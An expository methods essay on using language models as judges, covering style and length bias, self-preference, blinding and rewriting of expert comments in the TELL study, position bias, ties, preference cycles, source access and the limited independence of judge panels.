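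Soumik also compared a plain baseline prompt with eight other ways of running the judge. These added a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a second call with the order swapped, several runs or models, a reference answer, or a combination of these. Reasoning before the verdict reduced style bias most consistently, but only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No method reduced length bias in every judge.

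A judge can agree with people more often overall and still have a bias they don't share, so checking agreement alone can miss that bias. Combining the rubric, the reasoning and the swapped order raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on 400 MT-Bench comparisons from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its style bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

Markdown probably had little effect on TELL's win rate, since its published entry was an ordinary paragraph. Length may have mattered more, because some of the expert comments were very short. But Soumik didn't test the five judges on TELL's panel, and even whether their length bias favours longer or shorter text is unknown.

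### What hiding the names does

Blinding removes a real bias. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and a panel of language models chose which of two versions of a text better captured a given style. Both the people and the models strongly favoured versions they believed a person had written.

A "human" label can make a judge favour the expert's comment, while the writing style can make it favour the model's explanation. Removing the labels removes only the first bias, so a blinded comparison could favour the model more than an unblinded one. Blinding therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison, though that isn't a reason to leave the names on.

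In the library example, a judge that favours balanced, well-rounded sentences will tend to prefer the model's comment C to a teacher's blunt comment B, without using any information about who wrote them. If the model always writes in that style and the teachers never do, this preference helps the model on every essay, just as a label would. Shuffling the candidates doesn't remove the advantage, because the style moves with the text. Rewriting both sides in a similar style and limiting their length are attempts to reduce it.

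### Why more documents don't help

A larger sample makes a win rate more precise, but it doesn't correct a lean that is the same on every document. Roughly:

measured win rate = fair win rate + the judge's lean + chance error

Only the chance error shrinks as the number of documents grows, and it shrinks slowly. Halving it takes four times as many documents.

Suppose a model's comments are exactly as good as an expert's, so a fair judge would give a win rate of 50%, but the judge's lean raises it to 65%. With one comparison per document, the 95% interval is about 65% ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ n), where n is the number of documents. If each study happens to measure exactly 65%, the intervals are:

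| Documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 48–82% |
| 200 | 58–72% |
| 5,000 | 64–66% |

Only the smallest study's interval includes the true value. With 5,000 documents, the researchers would wrongly conclude, with near certainty, that the model is better than the expert.

Subtracting 15 points from every result wouldn't work either. A lean changes the verdict mostly when two candidates are close, so it adds less to the win rate when one side is much better. The lean may also vary with the subject and the writer. Żatuchin found that the cells of the grid differed by more than chance could explain, and that extra trials didn't reduce this extra variation. A future study with five models and 200 trials per cell would detect a five-point own-text premium 66% of the time. Running 3,000 trials per cell would raise that only to 85%, while using eight models with 200 trials per cell would raise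 it to 86%.

Adding judges helps if their biases differ. Averaging the verdicts of Llama and Claude would cancel some of the length bias that Soumik measured, but all five judges in that study favoured markdown, so no average of them would remove the style bias.

TELL's win rate of 72.3% is about 22 points above an even result, and the interval around it doesn't allow for a bias toward machine-written text. For GPT-4's abstracts, the models' choices and the assistants' differed by 17 points, and a bias of that size would account for most of TELL's advantage. Nobody has measured how strongly TELL's judges favour machine-written explanations like these, and rewriting the expert comments may have reduced the effect.

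## Hiding who wrote what: style, length and rewriting

The way researchers prepare the texts can change how much a judge's preference for machine prose affects the win rate. They have to choose the human comments, remove names and other clues to authorship, and decide whether to make the comments and the model explanations similar in style and length.

### Choosing comments and removing clues

Experts who comment on hundreds of texts write some of the comments in a hurry. A study can keep every comment, drop the short ones, or use only the best one on each text. Keeping every comment tests the model against the experts' everyday work, while the other two options test it against their more careful work. Any of these is reasonable if the researchers set the rule beforehand and report it.

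Creo and Ranganath filtered the comments for TELL's training but not for the comparison. The filtering removed more than a third of the 500 comments on the training articles. It dropped short comments, and the model that prepared the examples could also skip a comment if it couldn't find the expert's clues in the article. If the other 200 articles were similar, several hundred of the comments compared with TELL's explanations were too short or too vague to train on.

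The first step is to remove the writers' names. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that a label can bias a judge for or against a text. In TELL's published example, the judge received only an item number and the text of each candidate, without the expert's separate verdict and confidence rating. The text itself still included the verdict, and probably had to, because a judge can't tell whether evidence supports a conclusion without knowing the conclusion. A teacher's comment on an essay, by contrast, doesn't need to include the grade.

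Easily missed remarks can also reveal that a person wrote a comment. The TELL project's copy of the expert data, *real human detectors verdicts*, includes a comment that mentions a pattern in "previous entries" and another that begins "I know all the tells now". A model that explains one article at a time is unlikely to write either. One expert also opened several comments with the same phrase, "Here's why I think it's human-generated". An editor can delete such remarks without harming the argument, but tone and sentence rhythm are harder to remove because they run through the whole comment.

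### Leaving the style alone or rewriting it

Style normalisation means rewriting candidates in a similar style so that judges compare content. Without it, any bias towards machine prose counts against the experts. But rewriting changes the experts' words and may lose their point. In the library example, a rewriter might turn comment B, about people who go there to keep warm or use the internet, into "The essay could consider a wider range of library users," which is smoother but much less useful to the student.

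Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by not pairing human critiques with machine ones. They evaluated the human critiques only by checking them statement by statement, which depends less on style but gives no head-to-head win rate.

Creo and Ranganath rewrote the comments and told the judges to rate content and ignore writing style. They report only the results with rewritten comments, so readers can't tell how much the rewriting changed TELL's win rate.

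### Five comments before and after

The appendix to the TELL study prints the five expert comments on the hand-gestures article in both versions. Despite the rewriter's instructions, the meaning shifted in at least four of the five.

| Judge's rank | Expert's version | Rewritten version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The writing is "more simplistic" | The prose is "straightforward" | Slight |
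| 3 | The article has "researchers don't agree on", where AI would have put "disagree" | The article "avoids" the phrase "researchers don't agree on" | Reversed |
| 4 | A "highlighted sentence" has 40 words | The article features "a highlighted line" of about forty words | The expert's own highlighting now sounds like part of the article |
| 5 | The article has none of the "usual AI-repeated words" | It lacks "typical repetitive phrasing" | Words that AI overuses became repetition within the article |
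| 6 | The "professors" aren't called doctors, and the sources are "varied" | The "instructors" aren't called doctors, and the references are "all over the map" | Wrong job title, and praise that could pass for criticism |

The judge ranked the last comment sixth because it was "largely disconnected from the document" and made claims about "instructors/doctors" that weren't in the passage. The article, Novak's *Hand Gestures May Have Been the Start of Human Language* (2024), quotes a professor at the University of Reading and an associate professor at the University of California, Irvine. It doesn't call either of them a doctor, so the expert was right.

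The rewriter replaced "professors" with a word that the article never uses, and the judge faulted the comment for it. It was sensible to notice this, since Russell and colleagues found that AI articles written to sound human used titles such as "Dr." much more often than human articles did.

The rewrite doesn't fully explain the judge's complaint. The comment said that the article *didn't* call these people doctors, so the absence of the word "doctor" supports the comment. The judge seems to have misread it. The rest of the comment is vague, and even a faithful rewrite might have ranked low.

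Rewriting did more damage to the comment in third place. The expert had correctly noticed that Novak's article contains "researchers don't agree on", but the rewrite reversed this claim, an error that anyone with the article could check. The judge missed the error and criticised the comment only as speculative and vague. In the same ranking, the judge also marked down an accurate observation.

The judge may have read a different version of the article from the one on the magazine's website, because the copy in *real human detectors verdicts* has slightly different wording near the start. This matters for TELL's entry, which came first, because it mentions that the writer attributes some quotes with "adds", a word that isn't in the web version. Either the other version has the word or TELL invented it.

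This changed TELL's score here only if an accurate version of one of the comments would have beaten TELL. One example can't show how often that happened across the 1,000 rankings. But Creo and Ranganath rewrote only the experts' comments, so only the experts could lose a good point through rewriting.

The example also suggests that rewriting may not have made the styles alike. TELL's entry begins "I think this is human-written", and the sample the rewriter had to imitate begins almost identically, but none of the five rewritten comments begins that way. They use phrases like "blend seamlessly" and "Moreover", which sound more like a generic chatbot than TELL's plain first-person voice. If judges like chatbot prose, this difference may even have helped the experts.

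GPT-OSS 120B was both the rewriter and a judge. It compared five comments it had rewritten with one from a retrained model related to it, so it's hard to say which side any self-preference would have favoured.

### Whether disguise removes the bias

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested whether a judge stops favouring its own text when that text is harder to recognise. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, with the two answers shown in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

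In the important cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges that identified an answer as their own also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

For the first disguise, an outside model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers significantly less often (p < 0.01). To check whether the edit had made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the edited answers to judges that had written neither candidate. Those judges changed their preferences much less. In a separate check on 500 examples, people rated the original and edited versions as equal in quality.

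The second disguise is closer to what the TELL study did. The judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both candidates were in the judge's own style. The judges became better at picking out their own answers and favoured their own wrong ones more, even though the paraphrasing should have removed the remaining clues. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to judges going by which answer they agree with once the styles match.

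I would expect that effect to be weaker in the TELL study.

All six candidates in the published example reached the same verdict, so a judge has less to agree or disagree with. Some of the effect may also be ordinary error. Roytburg and colleagues argued that a judge that would itself give a wrong answer will often choose that answer regardless of who wrote it.

Another of Mahbub and Feng's experiments is more worrying for a comparison of explanations. They had each judge write the reasons for its competitor's correct answer. The three stronger judges were then more likely to choose that answer, although they had originally given a different one. Evidently, the wording of an explanation, or the kind of reasoning in it, could affect their choice.

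Paraphrasing may not hide the author at all. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase 30 of its own articles sentence by sentence. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o still identified all 30 as AI-written, while wrongly flagging two of 30 human articles. The experts' majority verdict also identified all 30 paraphrased articles. Fast-DetectGPT, an automatic detector, caught 30 out of 30 ordinary GPT-4o articles but only 17 of the paraphrased ones.

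o1-pro fooled GPT-4o far more often when given a list of giveaways to avoid. GPT-4o identified 17 of 30 articles as AI-written when o1-pro wrote without the list, but only two of 30 when it wrote with the list. The experts' majority verdict was still correct on all 30 articles written with the list. A 60-word comment offers fewer clues than a whole article, so the same disguises might work better on comments. Nobody has tested whether a judge can tell that a comment rewritten by a model was originally written by a person.

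### Checking a rewrite

A study that rewrites texts to hide who wrote them should rewrite both the model explanations and the expert comments, using a model unrelated to the candidates and the judges. Both sets of texts then risk having claims garbled, and both take on the rewriter's style. The treatment still isn't perfectly equal, because a text that already sounds like a chatbot needs less changing.

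People should then compare a random sample of the rewrites with the originals. Mahbub and Feng's reviewers judged whether two versions were equally good, which is enough for a two-word edit. For a full rewrite, reviewers should apply a stricter test and check whether the comment still makes the same claims about the text. If they find no changed claims in a sample of 100 rewrites, the share of all rewrites with changed claims is probably below 3%. A reviewer who had Novak's article would have had a good chance of catching the reversed quotation.

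Reporting the win rate with and without rewriting also helps. Suppose a model wins 80% of comparisons against the original comments and 70% against the rewritten ones. If the rewriting preserved the experts' claims, the ten-point drop is a reasonable estimate of how much the original styles favoured the model. If the rate stays at 80%, there may have been no style bias, or the rewriting may have removed a bias but weakened the experts' arguments by about the same amount. Distinguishing these two explanations requires checking whether the rewritten comments kept their meaning.

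Finally, researchers can ask a judge to find the machine's text among the six candidates. Guessing would succeed on about 33 of 200 articles, and more than about 44 would be hard to attribute to chance. A high score wouldn't prove that style revealed the author, because the judge may have relied on content. A low score is reassuring but not conclusive, since a judge can favor familiar wording without being able to identify its author.

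### Making length comparable

TELL's explanations averaged 444 characters and the experts' comments 357, so TELL's were about 24% longer. Creo and Ranganath don't say whether they measured the experts' comments before or after rewriting. The difference is small in the published example, where the five comments average about 300 characters before rewriting and 310 after. However, the shortest comment grew by more than a third, from 102 characters to 139, without gaining any evidence.

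The lengths vary a lot, with standard deviations of 157 characters for TELL and 204 for the experts. If they roughly follow a bell curve, TELL's text was longer in about 63% of comparisons, and a judge that always picked the longer text would have given TELL that win rate. There is no evidence that the judges did this, but the length gap is large enough to matter.

In the published example, the two longest candidates, at about 630 and 600 characters, took the first two places. The other candidates didn't rank in order of length, since a 191-character comment came third and a 300-character one came last.

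The simplest remedy is to give the model a length limit in its prompt, though models follow such limits only roughly. When Russell and colleagues asked for articles about as long as the human ones, o1-pro's averaged 814 words against 728 for the human articles, and Claude's averaged 711 against 793. The limit also changes what the study tests, because a result for 60-word explanations applies to longer ones only if the model's explanations are about equally good at both lengths.

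Matching keeps only pairs of similar length and does not change the texts. With a tolerance of 10%, only one of the five comparisons in TELL's published example would remain, the one against the longest expert comment. Matching also assumes that the remaining pairs are typical of the rest, which may not be true if most of them come from one expert who writes long comments or from articles that gave every expert a lot to say.

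Statistical adjustment keeps every comparison and estimates what would have happened at equal length. One common form is a logistic regression:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × (model's length − expert's length)

Here p is the model's chance of winning, b measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length, and a determines the chance of winning when the lengths are equal. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5 per 100 characters, the model wins about 65% of the time at equal length and about 74% of the time when its text is 86 characters longer than the expert's.

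This assumes that the formula describes the judges well, and that the extra length isn't what made the explanation better. The second assumption is doubtful for critiques. Sun and colleagues counted an average of 8.1 separate pieces of information in machine critiques and 3.3 in human ones. If the additional points are true and useful, adjusting for length makes the model's win rate too low, but if they are padding or mistakes, the unadjusted rate is too high. Sun and colleagues suspected that the human critiques contained fewer factual errors, so a study that adjusts for length should also check whether the extra points are true.

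## What the judge is shown and asked to do

Researchers have to decide how many texts a judge sees at once, what order they appear in, what other material accompanies them, and what question the judge answers. These choices can change a win rate even when the explanations stay the same.

### Pairs or a full ranking

Ranking's main advantage is that it takes fewer calls to the judges. With 200 documents, five experts and five judges, as in the TELL study, ranking all six candidates takes 200 × 5 = 1,000 calls. Comparing the model's explanation with each expert's comment in both orders takes 200 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 10,000 calls, each of which includes the document again. The rankings also compare the experts with each other, which shows whether one weak expert accounts for most of the model's wins. Including those comparisons in the pairwise method would bring its total to 30,000 calls.

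The drawback is that the five results from a ranking aren't independent. If a judge misreads the model's explanation and puts it last, the model loses to all five experts at once. With separate pairs, the judge has ten chances to read the explanation properly, though it may well make the same mistake each time.

The other candidates can also affect the result, as they did when Tripathi and colleagues replaced one of the three candidates. A ranking may weaken the blinding as well. A judge that sees five comments from people and one from a machine might pick out the machine's comment because it differs from the rest, a clue that a pair doesn't provide.

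Both formats put texts side by side, which may draw the judge's attention to superficial features. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM judges favored long answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared answers in pairs than when they assessed each answer alone. Tripathi and colleagues later found a similar preference for assertive and flattering rewrites. Jeong and colleagues also had the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. This reduced the bias on a test designed to mislead judges, and it did better on MT-Bench than assessing each answer alone.

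### The order of the candidates

Soumik found almost no position bias, but used pairs of identical answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found much more when the answers differed. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles to about a tenth of their length. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, 24% to 53% of the verdicts changed with the order, compared with the 50% expected if a judge chose at random.

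The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, three of the four favoured the first summary, and when it came last, all four favoured the second, though one only slightly. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orderings of a pair 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. So a rule such as "judges prefer the first answer" may not hold for a different prompt.

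The summaries were close to paraphrases of one another, so the judges had little besides position to distinguish them. Experts' comments usually differ more, so position probably matters less for them.

Randomising the order prevents position bias from consistently favouring one side, but it doesn't remove the bias from individual verdicts. Suppose a judge picks whichever comment comes first in 30 out of 100 comparisons, and prefers the model's in 80% of the other 70. With random order, the model wins on average 56 of the 70 and 15 of the 30, a win rate of 71%. Position bias has pulled the result towards 50%, and chance in the ordering typically moves it about three points either way.

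Judging each pair in both orders removes that luck and shows which verdicts depend on position. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that averaging both orders, instead of using one random order, made GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contradict one another 17% to 44% less often. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging made contradictions slightly more common because it turned many preferences into near-ties.

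Six candidates have 720 possible orders, too many to try. Six rotations are enough to put every candidate in every place once. In the example above they would take 6,000 calls, still fewer than comparing the candidates in pairs. Creo and Ranganath used one random order for each ranking. That shouldn't have favoured TELL, and may have made its 72.3% slightly too low.

### Ties and changed verdicts

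If a judge prefers a different comment when the order changes, researchers commonly record a tie. In the example with 100 comparisons, judging both orders would give 56 wins, 14 losses and 30 changed verdicts. The win rate depends on what happens to those 30:

| Treatment of the 30 | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as half a win | (56 + 15) ÷ 100 | 71% |
| Exclude them | 56 ÷ 70 | 80% |
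| Count only clear wins | 56 ÷ 100 | 56% |

Excluding ties moves a win rate further from 50%, unless it is already 50%. The win rate then measures how often the model wins when the judge has a stable preference.

Counting a changed verdict as half a win is a reasonable default, but a changed verdict doesn't prove that the two texts were equally good. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the summaries in each pair were. Pairs with changed verdicts scored 0.876 on average and the others 0.868, a negligible difference. This suggests that a judge's indecision is weak evidence that two texts are alike, though texts with similar meanings can still differ in quality.

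A judge can also declare a tie itself, if the prompt allows it. Ghiasvand and colleagues gave four judges the same 1,200 pairs of photo critiques, each with one critique by a model and one by a person. GPT-4o declared 81 ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared three, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 declared none. The way ties are counted can therefore change one judge's win rate but not another's. In one set of 100 pairs, GPT-4o preferred Gemma 4's critique 91 times, declared nine ties and never preferred the human critique. The published win rate is 91%, but it would be 95.5% if each tie counted as half a win and 100% if ties were excluded.

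The evidence on whether to offer a tie is mixed. Zarei and colleagues combined an "equal" option with an assessment of each criterion before the verdict, which reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But when Xu and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo declare ties after reasoning step by step, it kept all its preferences in both orders on 210 requests, down from 301.

Part of this difference may come from how consistency was defined. Zarei and colleagues counted a tie in both orders as consistent, while Xu and colleagues required the same answer to be ahead in both orders.

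### Preferences that go in a circle

Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If it prefers Z to X instead, the preferences form a cycle. This can happen even when the judge applies a sensible rule without error. Suppose it prefers whichever comment is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Comment | Concreteness | Plausibility | Grounding | Average |
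|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Suppose a judge compares three texts, X, Y and Z. Y beats X on plausibility and grounding, Z beats Y on concreteness and grounding, and X beats Z on concreteness and plausibility. The marks come from *TAME* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly revise their own work, but the criteria names are only illustrative. A judge that averaged the marks would rate all three texts equal. A judge that has to rank them must put one first, and the ranking won't show that each text beats one of the others and loses to the other on two of the three criteria.

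The measured rate at which LLM judges contradict themselves depends partly on what researchers count as a contradiction. Xu and colleagues treated near-even preferences as ties and counted a judge as inconsistent if, for example, it preferred X to Y and Y to Z but rated X and Z as tied. By that count, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on about 4% of requests when the three models being judged differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Without the rule for near-ties, every figure was below 3%. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found preference cycles in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5.

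An average can hide documents on which a judge is very inconsistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one. Even a low rate of cycles can affect many articles, because eight summaries make 56 sets of three. If each set had an independent 1% chance of a cycle, about 43% of articles would have at least one. The worst article is stronger evidence of inconsistency, since 30% of its sets formed cycles with one judge, more than the 25% expected from random choices.

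Ranking several models by their win rates against the experts relies on transitivity, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Measuring how often one model beats the experts doesn't. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single opponent, and repeated this with each model as the opponent. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. Some of the changes in rank were probably swaps between nearly equal models, but the changes are still a good reason not to compare win rates from studies with different experts.

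### Showing the judge the source

Without the library essay, a judge can't check comment A's claim that a figure has no source.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) measured how much worse a judge does without the source. It compared each judge's results with and without the source, using the same instructions and public datasets that already had error labels. In one test, three judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge caught and the share of supported claims it accepted, so guessing would score 0.5.

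Every judge that had the source documents did far better than any judge without them, even though the most expensive of the three judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

One example shows why the judge needs to see the source passages. An AI assistant answered that the passages it had found didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages too, the judge pointed out that the first one gave a price range per square foot.

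A judge without the source can also reject good work. When checking news summaries without the article, the main judge flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones.

These experiments tested whether judges could find errors, not whether they could choose the better of two critiques. Most of the team's numerical predictions failed, but the source helped in all eleven collections that supplied the 1,100 claims. It helped much less in some cases, with balanced accuracy rising only from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. Providing the source also doesn't guarantee that a judge will check it. In the comparison of TELL with the experts, a judge had the article but still missed a reversed quotation.

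Adding a good human summary next to the article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, and the judge then flagged 70% of correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it compared each sentence with the summary because that was easier than searching the article. On questions with a single correct answer, adding that answer helped.

A judge ranking comments might similarly discount a good observation because none of the other five comments includes it. This is speculative, since the team's judge received the human summary as a reference rather than as a competing text.

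Experts often comment on what a text lacks, such as the usual AI vocabulary or a source for a statistic, and the judge needs the whole text to check that something is absent. For a comment about a particular quotation, showing only the relevant parts of the source could work and would save money. In another test, a judge shown only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text, though it raised more false alarms.

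### The question in the prompt

A judge may pick different comments depending on whether it is asked which is more useful, more convincing or better grounded. Suppose a teacher, commenting on a student's essay, writes that the library published new visitor figures last month. If true, this may be the most useful comment the student gets, but a judge who has only the essay can't confirm it.

The questions also require different things of an LLM judge. To decide which comment is better grounded, it has to check claims against the source. To decide which is more useful, it has to predict what would help someone else. When asked which is more convincing, it may choose one that a language model would rate highly but that professors or students may not find convincing.

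*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used a separate prompt for each of three criteria to compare critiques of statistical models. In the other two studies in the table, the judge was asked for one overall verdict.

| Study | Question | Guidance | Material shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Which critique is more useful to the photographer? | Specific to the image, actionable, engages with what is visible | Photograph and post | A, B or tie |
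| Creo and Ranganath | Which explanations are most convincing? | Five criteria, without weights | Article | One ranking with scores |
| Li and colleagues | Which critique is more transparent? More actionable? More tailored? | Separate guidance for each question | Description and sample of the data, and the statistical model | Written comparison, then A or B, for each question |

A single verdict takes less compute and lets a judge recognise when one decisive observation outweighs several small faults. But it doesn't show which criteria decided the result, as with TELL's 72.3%.

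Separate verdicts on each criterion can reveal differences that an average would hide. Li and colleagues built a system that writes small programs to test a statistical model against data, then explains the results in words. Its critiques beat those from a simpler AI system about 97% of the time on transparency and 98% on being tailored to the model and data, but 76% on actionability, the criterion that matters most to a scientist trying to improve the model. The average across the three is about 90%.

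The wording of a criterion can also favour one side. For transparency, Li and colleagues told the judges to consider how clear the method behind a critique was, which helps a system that supplies its own code. This advantage is legitimate if readers want to check the work, and a statistician in the study did like having code to run. But it is weaker evidence that the criticism is important.

Ranking TELL's explanations separately on each of the five criteria would have taken 5,000 calls instead of 1,000. A judge could give all five verdicts in one call, but its verdict on one criterion might then influence the others. Researchers who need an overall winner also have to decide how to combine the verdicts, and a majority vote across criteria can produce cycles like the one between X, Y and Z.

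Some criteria are also harder to judge than others. Gupta and Kumar had their judges mark summaries from 1 to 5, then calculated how wide a range around each mark was needed to include the human mark at least 90% of the time. For relevance, the range covered about three of the five possible marks on average. For fluency and factual consistency, it covered about 4.9, so the judge's mark was almost no help in predicting the human one. The width of the range depended more on the criterion than on the choice of judge. The range for fluency may have been so wide because nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left judges little to distinguish.

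## Why panels are used and how independent their members are

Even a well-prompted judge misreads some comments and has its own biases. Researchers use panels of several models in the hope that the models err on different comments, so the other judges can outvote or dilute each mistake. How well this works depends on how much the judges differ, and recent evidence suggests that they differ less than one would expect from their brand names.

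### Condorcet's jury

The argument for panels goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury that decides by majority vote. If each juror chooses correctly between two options more than half the time, and the jurors err independently, a larger jury is right more often, with accuracy approaching 100% as it grows.

Suppose each judge independently picks the better of two comments 70% of the time. The majority of a three-judge panel is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), which adds up to 78.4%. A majority of five would be right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of nine 90.1%.

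Independence means that when one judge gets a pair of comments wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. If all nine judges always made the same mistakes, the panel would be right 70% of the time, the same as one judge. The theorem also implies that when independent judges are each wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often. If a polished but empty comment fools each judge 60% of the time, it will fool the majority of nine independent judges 73% of the time.

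*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses the theorem to explain why at least two people normally screen the papers for a literature review. It doesn't extend the argument to language models, because their errors are probably correlated. It describes a second model as useful only for flagging disagreements or for keeping any paper that either model would include.

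### Three small judges against GPT-4

When Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere published *Replacing Judges with Juries* in April 2024, GPT-4 was the usual judge. They tested whether a panel of three smaller models from different developers could do better: Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

Five of their six datasets consisted of factual questions. Each judge saw a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The team took the majority vote as the panel's verdict and compared it with the verdicts of human annotators. The sixth dataset contained 500 hard requests from Chatbot Arena, and the judges compared each model's answer with one from a version of GPT-4. For these requests, the team averaged the judges' scores on a five-point scale, because three judges often produced no clear majority.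 It then compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking from public votes.

The first three columns below give Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with people beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The last column gives the correlation with the public ranking.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
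| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| **Panel of three** | **0.763** | **0.906** | **0.867** | **0.917** |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column and cost seven to eight times less to run. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline on the factual questions. The task was mostly to match an answer to a reference, and the team suspected that GPT-4 was using too much outside knowledge. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel.

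The panel's lead over its best member was much smaller. It was 0.014 and 0.004 on two of the table's three sets of factual questions. On the third, HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better than the panel by 0.006.

The better argument for the panel was that it treated different models more evenly. On questions that required several look-ups, the team measured how far each judge's marks for different models differed from the human marks. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one of these datasets, models also got their most generous marks when they judged themselves. A panel of three reduces this bias, because if one judge overrates its own answers by six points and the other two are fair, the average is only two points too high.

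### Nine judges with the information of two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges depart from Condorcet's assumption. In the main test, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The library closes at six" contradicts "The library is open all night". One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer. The nine judges were two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

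The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error patterns, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

To turn this into an effective number of judges, Kohli recorded which sentence pairs each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. The correlation is 1 if two judges always err on the same sentence pairs and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average across all pairs of judges was 0.391.

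The formula comes from survey research, where respondents from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Suppose each of k judges has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the panel's average contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by k²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) ÷ k

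With n independent judges, the variance would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Kohli's panel of nine is equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 and an unlimited number to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, so doubling a panel of five would add very little.

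Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94, possibly because reasoning led them to the same mistakes. The effective number was 1.99 in a separate test where the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers and the right choice was known. This task is closer to comparing explanations.

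### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Judges will share some mistakes because some items are hard for everyone. To account for this, Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much the 100 people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the 22-point gap between the real and the simulated panel, or 13.5% with finer groups.

In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) used 27,842 test questions and reached almost the opposite conclusion. The models agreed substantially, with a median agreement of 0.498 after allowing for chance. Once Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, practically zero, although a newer panel of ten models retained a small positive correlation.

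The two studies probably disagree because they define difficulty differently. Zinner used an item-response model, a method from exam design, to infer how hard each question was from the models' answers. If people find a question easy but nearly all models get it wrong, Zinner counts it as hard, while Kohli counts it as a shared error. The distinction matters for understanding the models, but a panel gets the question wrong under either definition.

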